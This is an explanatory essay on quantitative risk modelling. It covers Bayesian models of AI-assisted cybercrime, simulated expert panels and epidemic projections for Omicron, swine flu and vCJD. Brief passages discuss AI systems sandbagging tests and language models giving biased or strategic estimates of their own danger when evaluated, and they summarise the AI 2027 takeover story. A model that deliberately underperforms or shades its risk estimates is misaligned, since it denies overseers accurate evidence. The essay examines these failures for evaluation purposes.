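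A modeller who wrongly treats the five steps as independent will underestimate the probability of the attack. The modeller will also exaggerate the effect of AI, because the model multiplies together the small improvements at each step.

SaferAI's models avoid part of this problem by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. If skill matters as in the example, the right answers for the five steps are about 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%, which multiply to 30%. But an expert who forgets this condition and answers 50% for every step will produce an estimate of 3%. The models also leave out some connections. If AI makes an attack more likely to succeed, more criminals will probably attempt it, but Murray and colleagues did not link the number of attempts to the chance of success.

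### A network for risk thresholds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley propose using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI system has become too dangerous. AI companies' own thresholds for cyber risk mostly describe a capability, such as automating attacks on well-defended targets, and they argue that these thresholds are only weakly connected to evidence. Their network would include test results, attackers' behaviour, defences and how a company deploys its system. It would give a probability for each of several levels of risk, such as low, medium, high and intolerable.

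When an analyst enters a new test score, the probabilities change throughout the network. The analyst can also work backwards by setting the final variable to "intolerable" and seeing which causes become more likely. SaferAI's models trace particular attacks in more detail, but the Berkeley network would represent defences more fully.

The Berkeley proposal combines judgement with data by treating an expert's answer as if it came from an imaginary set of observations. Suppose an expert predicts that 30% of attempts will succeed, and analysts then observe 50 real attempts, of which 25 succeed. If the expert's answer counts as 10 imaginary attempts, the combined estimate is 28 out of 60, or 47%. If it counts as 100, the estimate is 55 out of 150, or 37%. The proposal would set the number of imaginary attempts by the expert's own confidence, so an overconfident expert would make the estimate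 slower to change as contrary evidence came in.

In their later workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues acknowledge some limits of the design. The arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. The number of probabilities to supply also grows quickly, since a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs one for each of 1,024 combinations. No network can determine where "intolerable" begins, which the Berkeley researchers regard as a question for society, not statisticians.

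### What the nine models showed

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with the best performance that AI systems had reached on the two benchmarks by October 2025, and with a hypothetical system able to solve all the tasks. Estimated damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios at the 2025 level, and rose further with the hypothetical system. Neither amateurs nor professionals consistently benefited more from AI, and no single one of the four factors accounted for most of the uplift across the scenarios.

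Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the estimators thought AI tools might mislead expert attackers or slow them down. In the espionage model, several small reductions together lowered the total a lot. Estimated damage also fell because many of the baseline curves had a long upper tail, while the new ones were often narrower and more symmetrical. For example, if a curve from 50 to 450 with a peak at 100 narrows to 60 to 140 with the same peak, its average falls from 150 to 100 even though the best guess is unchanged.

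The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but thinks the models can help with comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. Using them to compare steps within an attack is reasonable, but comparisons between scenarios are less reliable because the technical effect depends on how lopsided each scenario's baseline was.

The uncertainty ranges mostly widened as AI capability increased. In the ransomware model that the human experts estimated, a minority of very high values pulled the average uplift above the range containing the middle half of the results.

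The models make testable predictions. One model implies that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will launch substantially more attacks. Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice.

### The damage from a computer worm

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), starts from a hypothetical ability instead of a benchmark score. It covers malicious programs that spread from computer to computer and destroy data, as NotPetya did in 2017. The researchers identified one rare and difficult skill as the main obstacle to making such a worm, then considered what would happen if AI gave that skill to a quarter of moderately skilled attackers.

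The estimates drew on past worms, a model of attackers' capability and willingness and the resulting damage, and a pilot survey of a small number of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters. Under the assumption that the skill became widely available, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

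These figures apply only if the skill spreads, so a year without a $10 billion worm would provide little evidence of their accuracy unless many attackers had gained the skill. Even then, the evidence would be weak, because a tripled probability can still be low.

The researchers conclude that AI companies have good reason to test for this ability. But the experts disagreed about which policies on releasing and safeguarding AI systems would reduce the risk most. An estimate of the damage an ability would cause once widespread cannot resolve that disagreement, because it does not measure how well each policy would stop the ability from spreading or help defenders prepare.

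### Language models as stand-in experts

Human experts had covered only one of SaferAI's nine models, so the team used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight. They gave it five invented professional profiles and treated its answers as those of five experts. A human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

The team could compare human and simulated experts on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound when estimates are multiplied, so halving each of three factors cuts their product to an eighth. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were much larger than the simulated experts', sometimes more than ten times as large. If the human experts are nearer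 the truth, the risk estimates from the other eight models may be far too low.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid an AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a simulated panel to estimate it from other systems' scores. Panels using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the panels did little better than chance, so they had been drawing on knowledge of the systems. But the panellists' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

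This evidence about benchmark scores is encouraging, but a regulator needs to know about crimes. Estimates of crime are compared only with human judgement, which is an uncertain standard. In an earlier SaferAI study, two panels of experts estimated how likely criminals with AI help were to succeed at one step of an attack, and their answers differed by an average of 17 percentage points. GPT-5.1 was within five points of one of the panels.

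Simulated panels are cheap enough to rerun when a result looks wrong. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study, their panels estimated an average ransom below its value without AI. The briefing listed the share of victims who pay (30%) and the amount those victims pay ($550,000). Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two to get $165,000 per victim, although the question was only about victims who pay. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

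Five simulated experts are not independent if they are all profiles run on the same language model. Answers from different profiles on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and only 0.5 after discussion. Answers from the same profile on two different models still differed by 4.4 points after discussion. When a simulated panel agrees, a regulator should therefore check whether a different language model would give the same answer. Agreement between epidemic models likewise means little if they all make the same assumption about behaviour.

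A deeper objection is that the method is circular, because language models would be estimating the danger of language models. Jackson and colleagues warn that the models' answers could become biased, or even strategic, as they grow more capable and better at recognising when they are being evaluated. SaferAI's study comes close to having a model assess its own danger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 set the 2025 level of performance on Cybench, and it also estimated how much an AI system at that level would help criminals. There is no sign that it deliberately lowered its estimates. They could equally reflect caution, since some human experts are just as conservative. But without a record of real outcomes, nobody can rule out bias, and a developer whose own product estimates low risks has a conflict of interest. Using another company's model would remove that conflict, but not any bias that language models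 share.

### Attacks missing from the list

Nine scenarios cannot cover all cybercrime, and Murray and colleagues do not estimate the total. Each scenario also omits some routes an attacker could take. Modellers can allow for these with a "leak" term, the chance that an attacker succeeds by a route the model omits. If the listed routes have a 10% chance of success and an unlisted one has an independent 5% chance, the overall chance of success is 14.5%. SaferAI's models set the leak to zero for simplicity.

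Gaps like these lower the estimate of total harm, but other simplifications raise it. The SaferAI team assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, with no effective safeguards, and that defenders do not respond with new measures. A model can therefore omit most routes to harm and still overstate the total if it sufficiently overestimates the harm from the routes it includes.

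Nuclear engineers also had to account for many possible kinds of accident. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 divided accidents into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. This approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, suits a reactor because engineers can list its parts and most of the ways they fail, but there is no such list for a general-purpose AI system.

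*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, offers a more systematic way to search for hazards. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the actions it can take and the areas of society it could affect. They trace chains of causes forwards from the system and backwards from possible harms, and record their reasoning in a workbook. To estimate likelihood, they multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm, then report a broad band instead of a precise figure.

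Murray and colleagues call this search systematic but warn that it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Broad probability bands are easier to defend than exact probabilities but less useful for choosing safeguards. If a band covers 1% to 10%, a safeguard that cuts the risk from 6% to 4% leaves the rating unchanged.

### Biological weapons and loss of control

The SaferAI team believes its method will also work for biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems, but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are the easiest of these to model because they happen constantly, so there are at least some data on how often they succeed and what they cost, and because the MITRE catalogue gives modellers a common list of attack steps. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent catalogue for biological attacks or loss of control.

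Biological attacks are so rare that their absence is one of the main pieces of evidence of how likely they are. If the chance of a major attack were 10% a year, the probability of going thirty years without one would be only about 4%. But thirty years without an attack would be unsurprising whether the chance was 1% a year or 0.01%, so the record can rule out high estimates but can't show which low estimate is right. Data from before attackers had AI assistance also reveal little about the risk once they have it. Modellers therefore have to rely on expert judgement, and fewer people know both biology and AI than know both cybersecurity and AI.

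Modellers can estimate how much AI increases the harm from ransomware by comparing it with the harm ransomware would cause without AI. They have no such baseline for loss of control, because an AI system cannot escape human control in a world without AI.

Test scores are also harder to trust in this case, because an AI system might deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or its testers might fail to bring out what it can do. Either would lower the estimates of harm in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect that if modellers included the probability of such hidden ability, it would outweigh every other parameter. Running more of the same tests would not reduce that uncertainty, because the hidden ability would be missing from those results too.

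## Forecasts, projections, scenarios and reasonable worst cases

The Centre for the Governance of AI estimated how much damage computer worms would do if AI spread a rare skill among attackers. To predict next year's damage, an analyst would also need to know how likely the skill is to spread. Epidemic modellers have had bitter public arguments about this difference between saying what will happen and saying what would happen if something else did. Four terms help to keep such statements apart. A hospital preparing for winter flu can illustrate them:

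- A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with a probability or a range. "There is an 80% chance that we will have between 200 and 400 flu patients on 1 February."
- A scenario is a set of conditions chosen for study, which need not be likely. "Schools stay open and the vaccine works badly."
- A projection is a statement of what would happen if stated conditions held. "If schools stay open and the vaccine works badly, we will have about 700 patients."
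- A reasonable worst case is a bad but plausible outcome used for contingency planning, not the expected one. "We should have a plan for 900 patients."

Officials do not always use the words this way. According to the UK government's *Epidemiological Modelling Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), true forecasts look only a few days ahead because the uncertainty beyond that is too great. But a statement about next year is still a forecast if it comes with a probability or a range, however wide. An estimate is a projection if it depends on a condition to which nobody has attached a probability. Shorter-range estimates can therefore be projections too. SPI-M-O, the group of academic modellers that advised the British government during the COVID-19 pandemic, warned in *Medium-term projections, 2 December 2021* (2021) that its figures did not account for future policy.

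### Why scenarios need weights

An expected value is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. To calculate it from a set of scenarios, a modeller needs the probability of each scenario as well as the outcome under it:

expected deaths = the sum, over all scenarios, of (probability of the scenario × expected deaths if it happens)

Suppose that a new variant of a virus could be mild, moderate or severe. Two experts agree that deaths would peak at 100 a day if it is mild, 1,000 if it is moderate and 5,000 if it is severe, but they disagree about how likely each case is:

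| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Expected peak in daily deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% | 20% | 10% | 770 |
| Pessimist | 20% | 30% | 50% | 2,820 |

They accept the same three projections, yet the pessimist expects nearly four times as many deaths. A minister who receives only the projections cannot calculate an expected value. The plain average, 2,033, assumes that each scenario has a one-in-three chance, so it depends on how many scenarios the modellers happened to run. If they split the severe scenario into two versions with 5,000 deaths each, the average rises to 2,775 without any new information about the virus.

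Ministers do not need probabilities for the conditions they control. A government deciding whether to close pubs needs to compare what would happen with pubs open and with pubs closed, and for each choice it needs the odds of the things it does not control, such as the severity of the variant. If closing pubs would save 20 lives a day with a mild variant and 1,000 with a severe one, whether the benefit justifies the cost depends on how likely each variant is.

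The same calculation applies to worms. If they would cause $10 billion of damage a year if the rare skill does not spread and $30 billion if it does, the expected annual damage is $12 billion at a 10% chance of spread and $26 billion at an 80% chance.

### Omicron in December 2021

Scientists in southern Africa identified the Omicron variant in late November 2021. By the middle of December, Omicron infections in England were doubling about every two days, and ministers had to decide whether to go beyond the light restrictions they had just introduced under the name Plan B. In SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021), the modellers gave ranges for three levels of restriction, based on work at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and the University of Warwick. All the figures are for England:

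| Restrictions | Peak hospital admissions a day | Peak deaths a day |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B | 3,000 to 10,000 | 600 to 6,000 |
| Tighter rules, like Step 2 of the reopening in spring 2021 | 3,000 to 7,000 | 500 to 3,000 |
| Close to a full lockdown, like Step 1 (peaks while the rules last) | 1,500 to 5,000 | 200 to 2,000 |

Ministers kept Plan B. Deaths in England peaked at a seven-day average of 202 a day, according to Streicher and colleagues. That is a third of the lowest figure in the Plan B range and a thirtieth of the highest.

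SPI-M-O wrote above the table that these were "not forecasts or predictions", but the same document did contain a forecast. The modellers considered it "highly likely" (defined as a probability of 80% to 90%) that England would have between 1,000 and 2,000 admissions a day by the end of the year. They could say so because many of those patients had already caught the virus. They gave no probabilities for the peak, which depended on things they did not know.

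### The argument over missing probabilities

On 18 December Fraser Nelson, editor of the British magazine The Spectator, questioned SPI-M-O's chair, Graham Medley, on Twitter, an exchange he recounts in *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*. Analysts at the bank JP Morgan had noticed that the London team assumed Omicron was as deadly as the earlier Delta variant. When the analysts assumed milder disease, they found that COVID-19 patients would fill only a third as many beds at the end of January as at the peak a year before. Nelson asked why the modellers had not presented such a scenario. "We generally model what we are asked to model," Medley answered, adding that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations that required a decision. Nelson suspected that ministers were not seeing the most likely outcome.

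Medley and five colleagues replied four days later in The Spectator's *SPI-M modellers* (2021). They wrote that they had given the government best, worst and intermediate cases, and that some groups had assumed Omicron was less severe than Delta. The projected waves ranged from smaller than the previous winter's to many times larger. The modellers said it was impossible to tell which scenarios were more likely. On 24 December the UK government added that the models produced scenarios, not forecasts, and that the modellers had considered severities from 10% to 100% of Delta's.

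The 10% figure is correct, but the headline table of 15 December used severities of 20% to 50%. SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021) lists both teams' assumptions. The London team assumed that Omicron was intrinsically as severe as Delta, while the Warwick team tried 100%, 50%, 20% and 10% of Delta's severity.

The omission may have mattered, because the modellers had already run a scenario that probably covered the actual admissions. At 20% severity, the Warwick team projected a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 admissions a day in England without further measures. Its projected admissions rise in proportion to severity, so at 10% the range would have been roughly 1,500 to 4,500. The actual peak was probably around 2,000, judging from the 202 deaths and the 10% death rate among hospital patients that Streicher and colleagues report. The match does not show that Omicron was only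 10% as severe, because a smaller wave of infections would also have reduced admissions.

The UK government argued that how fast Omicron spread mattered more than how severe it was. If Omicron was half as severe as Delta, one doubling of infections would cancel the benefit, and admissions would rise just as fast but two days later. This is true only until infections stop doubling. For a wave of a given size, halving the severity halves admissions at the peak, when hospitals are most likely to run out of beds.

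In evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in March 2022, Medley defended the lack of probabilities (*UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks*, 2022). He described uncertainty about the variant's biology, government policy and public behaviour. Experts could have put odds on the biology but had no time, and nobody knew what ministers or the public would do. He compared the scenarios to a savings plan, whose seller may show the returns at several interest rates but may not say which rate to expect. If modellers singled out one scenario, he said, ministers would focus on it and forget the uncertainty. SPI-M-O had named a likely scenario in September and been wrong. Danish modellers had also named one once, for Delta, and stopped the practice after the peak exceeded their estimate.

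Uncertainty about policy is a weak reason for leaving out probabilities, because modellers can give a separate set for each policy. The failures in Britain and Denmark are also poor evidence against probabilities, because both groups had singled out one scenario. If scenarios were given probabilities such as 50%, 30% and 20%, readers would still see the alternatives.

The comparison with a savings plan fails because savers can look up interest rates and past returns, while ministers have no independent way to judge how severe a new variant is. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, similarly argued that ministers had to decide using some view of the odds, and that without the modellers' educated guess they would have to rely on an uneducated one. Medley replied that the modellers' guesses might be only 10% better than anyone else's, but agreed that nobody had tested this.

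At least one outside expert, the epidemiologist and hospital doctor Raghib Ali, did offer a judgement. Before the cabinet met on 20 December, he told one of its members that the most likely outcome was the best case or something better. He based this on how people had changed their behaviour in earlier waves and on what doctors in South Africa had told him. He was right, but one success does not show how reliable such judgements are. Ali told MPs that he still found the models useful because they gave him a range of scenarios to judge.

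Medley had reason to share Knight's worry that people can trust a guess too much once it is expressed as a number. But ministers could not avoid judging how likely the scenarios were. By keeping Plan B, they acted as if the worst outcomes were unlikely enough to risk.

### Scoring a projection after the event

If SPI-M-O made no forecast, it may seem unfair to compare its range with the number of people who died. Streicher and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair, and make the same argument about projections from July 2021. For December, their reasoning runs:

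1. SPI-M-O projected that under Plan B, deaths in England would peak at between 600 and 6,000 a day.
2. The government kept Plan B.
3. When the condition of a projection comes true, the projection becomes a forecast of what will actually happen.
4. Deaths in England peaked at 202 a day.
5. So the forecast was wrong.

The logic is sound if Plan B was the only condition. The statement "if it rains, the match will be cancelled" is wrong if it rains and the match goes ahead. But if the full statement was "if it rains and the pitch has no cover, the match will be cancelled", a match played in the rain on a covered pitch doesn't prove it wrong. Similarly, a defender of SPI-M-O can say that other assumptions failed even though ministers kept Plan B.

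Some of them did fail. Medley told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that people had cut their contacts about as much as in a lockdown. He also said that the modellers had not known how well the faster booster campaign would work, and that Omicron had a shorter generation time (the time between one infection and the next) than Delta. Ali noted that the outcome looked much like the projection for a near-lockdown. The observed 202 deaths a day was just inside that projection's range, which started at 200.

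These assumptions were of different kinds, however. The modellers assumed that Omicron had Delta's generation time because they had no better estimate, not because anyone wanted to know what would happen if it did. An error there counts against the projection, even if it was excusable. It can also be a large error. If each person infects others after exactly T days and infections grow at a rate r, the reproduction number is:

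R = exp(r × T)

With SPI-M-O's growth rate of 0.4 a day, R is 7.4 if the generation time is five days but only 3.3 if it is three. Stopping growth would require preventing 86% of transmission in the first case and 70% in the second. Assuming too long a generation time therefore makes the epidemic look harder to stop than it is.

Behaviour is more plausibly a condition of the projection. SPI-M-O stated that its modelling assumed people would react to the rules as they had to similar ones before, and that voluntary changes could make a big difference in either direction. If caution explains the low death toll, the projection may have been correct for a population that did not become more careful. But it was then of limited help to ministers, who needed to know how people would probably behave. The modellers also had recent evidence that behaviour could change suddenly. In July 2021, transmission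 had fallen sharply as large numbers of people isolated after being told they had been near an infected person. Medley called those few days more effective than any lockdown.

If every assumption counts as a condition, no projection can be wrong, because some assumption always fails. To prevent this, modellers could list in advance which assumptions are conditions and which are their estimates. Afterwards, they could rerun the model with the conditions that occurred, such as the real fall in contacts, but leave their estimates unchanged. If the model then produced about 200 deaths a day, the original projection would have failed only because its conditions did not hold. If it still produced more than 600, the estimates or the model's structure would be at fault. Streicher and colleagues recommend a similar test, and say that the government's advisers never ran one. In *New approach needed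 to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, published by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Freedman likewise urged modellers to publish post-mortems explaining why the numbers turned out differently.

No such test has settled how much of the gap was due to behaviour, so the evidence does not establish that the model itself was wrong. The criticism of the range is better founded. Medley told MPs that modellers hope their lowest case will look better than reality, and that "in this case it did not". The range failed by that standard, but it is harder to say how badly, because SPI-M-O never stated how likely the outcome was to fall inside it. A modeller who gives many 90% ranges should expect one in ten to miss.

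Critics could also have challenged the top of the range before anyone knew the outcome. Streicher and colleagues divide the highest figure for deaths, 6,000 a day, by the highest for admissions, 10,000 a day, and get a ratio of 60%. In England the ratio had fallen from 43% in the first wave to 32% in the next and 16% with Delta. Nothing known about Omicron suggested that the ratio would rise to 60%. SPI-M-O described the table as an imprecise summary of different models, so the two figures may not have come from the same runs. Even so, the high ratio should have led someone to ask how deaths could reach 6,000 a day.

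Streicher had published an alternative on 19 December 2021. He scaled up the peak in deaths in the South African province of Gauteng to allow for unrecorded deaths, and arrived at a worst case of 350 deaths a day for the UK, or about 295 for England. This was much closer to the 202 observed, but it is less of a success than it would be for a forecast, because a worst case is compatible with any lower number.

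### Swine flu and the 65,000 deaths

By 6 July 2009 the UK had recorded ten deaths from a new H1N1 influenza virus, known as swine flu. Ten days later the government released planning figures that allowed for up to 65,000 deaths. The Independent's *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu* reported that Liam Donaldson, the Chief Medical Officer for England, called the number a reasonable worst case and not a prediction. By 18 March 2010 the UK had recorded 457 deaths, 342 of them in England. As a forecast, the planning figure would have been more than 140 times too high.

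The planning figure of 65,000 deaths assumed a death rate of 0.35%, according to a news story archived by News Sniffer, which tracks changes to articles. At that rate, 65,000 deaths would require about 18.6 million people, or 30% of the population, to fall ill. When advisers later cut the assumed rate to 0.1%, the planning figure fell to 19,000. In July, they had had little evidence for the rate because many infections were mild, so doctors could count the deaths but not the people infected.

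The planning figure of 65,000 should be judged by whether an outcome that bad was plausible enough in July 2009 to justify the preparations, not by what happened later alone. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review for the four UK governments, found unease about this among the people involved. The planners had combined reasonable worst cases for each parameter. Each value might be plausible, but the combination became less likely with every parameter they added. Some of those Hine interviewed thought the chance of such an outcome became "vanishingly small".

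A model of AI-assisted crime that multiplies four factors has the same problem. Suppose each factor has a 5% chance of exceeding three times its middle estimate. Multiplying the four high values gives damage 81 times the middle estimate. But if the factors are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution, a common skewed curve, the damage has a 5% chance of exceeding nine times the middle estimate and only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding 81 times. If the factors all rise and fall together, the chance of exceeding 81 times is 5%. The planner should take the worst case from the distribution of total damage instead of multiplying the worst values of the factors.

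In a pandemic flu plan published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), British planners assumed that up to half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of those people would die, which gives about 750,000 deaths. They acknowledged that combining the figures "can be misleading" and that high values for both were relatively unlikely, but still recommended the total for national planning.

Hine also criticised the phrase "reasonable worst case", which many people took to mean that the outcome was fairly likely. Donaldson had carefully explained the figure of 65,000 deaths and some journalists reported it responsibly, but the impression spread that it was the government's prediction. Hine recommended that health departments reconsider the term and that a working group review how planners calculate such figures, but she did not propose a method herself.

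A stated probability would remove much of the ambiguity. The UK government later defined a reasonable worst case as a bad outcome that is "unlikely but not impossible", which could mean one chance in ten or one in a million. The Dutch dike standard of a 1-in-1,250 yearly chance let anyone see how much protection it was meant to give and argue for more or less. At the Omicron hearing, the MP Aaron Bell asked Medley for a probability, because a government can prepare for a 1-in-20 risk but not for every 1-in-10,000 risk. Medley said that the modellers deliberately did not assign such probabilities.

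Hine found that in 2009, after the first wave, modellers had better data and forecast the second wave very accurately. The government never used these forecasts in public because it was still concentrating on the planning figures. She thought officials should publish forecasts regularly, so that no single set of numbers would attract so much attention. She also wanted ministers to choose deliberately between preparing for the worst case and preparing for the most likely outcome while watching for signs of something worse. She suggested that the lack of information in 2009 had tended to push them towards the worst case by default.

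### AI 2027

In April 2025 a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass human abilities. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. Many readers took the title as a prediction.

The authors' actual forecasts were later and much less certain. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028 when AI 2027 was published, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, meaning that each thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by that date. The group uses AGI to mean AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work.

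The story was set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication it was only his mode, the single most likely year. Another co-author said so at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and admitted that changing the date would also have been "annoying". To see how the mode and median can differ, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 22% in 2027, 18% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and assigns the remaining 38% to later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is a 78% chance that AGI will not arrive that year, and the median is the end of 2028.

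The detail makes the story even less likely. If a story has twenty independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them are right is 12%. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but they thought it useful to work through a specific case, even an unlikely one. A regulator can use such a story to check, for example, whether an emergency plan would work if AI progress were that fast. But the regulator can't calculate the expected harm from the story alone.

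Both authors pushed their AGI medians back over the following months:

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The American business magazine Inc wrote that the expert had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing the date. The AI Futures Project objected that its authors had never been confident about 2027, and that several articles compared the old mode with a new median or with the output of a new model. Going from 2027 to the end of 2030 looks like a delay of almost four years, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by two to three. Some articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a result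 that used Lifland's settings.

The group accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It had also published forecasting models alongside the story and put a year in the title, which gave readers some reason to think the story was a forecast.

The next revisions shortened the timelines instead. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for a different milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group shortened its timelines slightly again and expressed somewhat more confidence in them.

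Critics can fairly check the story's individual events against what happens, and Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that progress was somewhat slower than in the story. But reaching the end of 2027 without AGI would not refute his April 2025 forecast, which put at least half of the probability on 2028 or later.

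## What an uncertainty range covers and leaves out

SPI-M-O's range for the Omicron wave, 600 to 6,000 deaths a day, was wide, and the outcome still fell outside it. An uncertainty range covers only the doubts that the modellers put into it. In an epidemic they may be unsure about:

- parameters, such as the share of infected people who die;
- data, such as how many infections the tests miss;
- structure, such as whether the model needs another route of infection;
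- future policy, such as whether the government will close schools.

Modellers usually include uncertainty about parameter values in the range, because a computer can repeat a calculation with thousands of different values. They often add chance variation and some allowance for errors in the data. They seldom include doubts about the model's structure, because testing them means building another model. The group that varied 19 of CovidSim's parameters, for example, did not change the rest of the simulation. Modellers normally give a separate range for each future policy scenario. A reader who sees only the lowest and highest figures cannot tell which of these uncertainties they reflect.

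### Deaths from mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, broke out in British cattle in the 1980s. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2002) estimated in *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD* that about 750,000 infected animals entered the human food supply in Great Britain. In 1996 the government announced a possible link between BSE and a new, fatal brain disease in humans, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD). People can carry the infection for many years without symptoms, and doctors had no test to identify these carriers.

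In 2000 the epidemiologist Roy Anderson estimated that between 63 and 136,000 people in the UK would die from eating infected beef. He later told the British magazine Prospect that nobody had known how infectious the beef was or how long the disease took to appear. "I think in a normal world we wouldn't have published," he said.

Those two gaps allowed such a huge range because a few early deaths fit both a small epidemic and a large one. Suppose everyone who caught the disease did so in the same year, and 100 people have died so far. If those 100 are half of all the people it will eventually kill, another 100 will die. If they are only one in a thousand, another 99,900 will die. The difference appears later, when deaths in the small epidemic start to fall while those in the large one keep rising.

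British deaths began to fall in 2001. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, in *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, published in April 2003, report how their range narrowed as a result:

| Data up to the end of | Deaths in that year | Upper end of the 95% range for future deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 28 | about 50,000 |
| 2001 | 20 | about 7,000 |
| 2002 | 17 | 540 |

The upper end fell by a factor of more than 90 in two years. Ghani and colleagues attribute this entirely to the falling number of deaths and the stable ages of the people who died. Their best estimate was now 40 further deaths, and the lower end of the range was 9.

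They then added a survey of appendixes that surgeons had removed in the late 1990s. One of the 8,318 samples contained the abnormal protein found in vCJD patients. Including the survey raised the best estimate to 100 deaths and the upper end of the range to 2,600. The deaths best fitted a small epidemic, but the survey best fitted a larger one. Nobody knew how reliably the test detected infection, or whether people who tested positive would ever fall ill.

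Even the wider of these two ranges left out important uncertainties. Every patient tested by then had the same variant of one gene. About 40% of the population shares that variant, and the projections covered only those people.

| Type of doubt | How the 2003 projections dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Included: the team fitted the incubation period and infectiousness to the deaths |
| Data | Partly included: the range allows for chance variation in yearly deaths, but adding the appendix survey produced a different range |
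| Structure | Mostly omitted: people with other gene variants never fall ill, and people never infect each other |
| Future policy | Omitted: new rules for blood donors can make no difference if people never infect each other |

Other teams' models had the same gaps. In a 2003 review, *The epidemics of bovine spongiform encephalopathy and variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease*, Smith noted that research groups' upper limits differed by a factor of ten. Yet all the groups assumed that only people with the susceptible gene variant would fall ill, and none allowed for infection through blood or surgical instruments. A minister who took the lowest and highest figures from all the teams would still have had a range that left out these uncertainties.

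The UK has recorded 178 cases, and the last known patient died in 2016 (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*). Of these patients, 121 had died by the end of 2002, which leaves 57 later deaths. The 2003 model did not cover the three people who caught the disease from blood transfusions or the one confirmed patient with a different gene variant, so about 53 of the later deaths can be compared with its projections. That number is inside both ranges and fairly close to the best estimate of 40.

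The uncertainties left out of the range turned out to matter little, but the range couldn't show that, so Ghani and colleagues had to argue for it separately. They reasoned that people with other gene variants must either resist infection better or take longer to fall ill, and that many of those who took longer would die of something else first.

*Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) added some of the missing parts to a new model: the other gene variants, carriers who never fall ill, and blood transfusions. Roberts and colleagues give the 2010 forecast as 390 future cases, with a 95% range from 84 to 3,000. The upper end was higher than either upper end from 2003, even though there were by then fewer than five new cases a year. The range had grown because it covered more sources of uncertainty. Only about 11 deaths have followed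 so far, but the forecast runs for decades.

The shape chosen for a single curve can also change a forecast. Roberts and colleagues expect an average of 2.7 further cases if incubation periods follow a log-normal curve, and 6.6 if they follow a Cauchy curve, which allows for more very long incubations. A reader who saw only one of these figures would not know how much it depended on the choice of curve.

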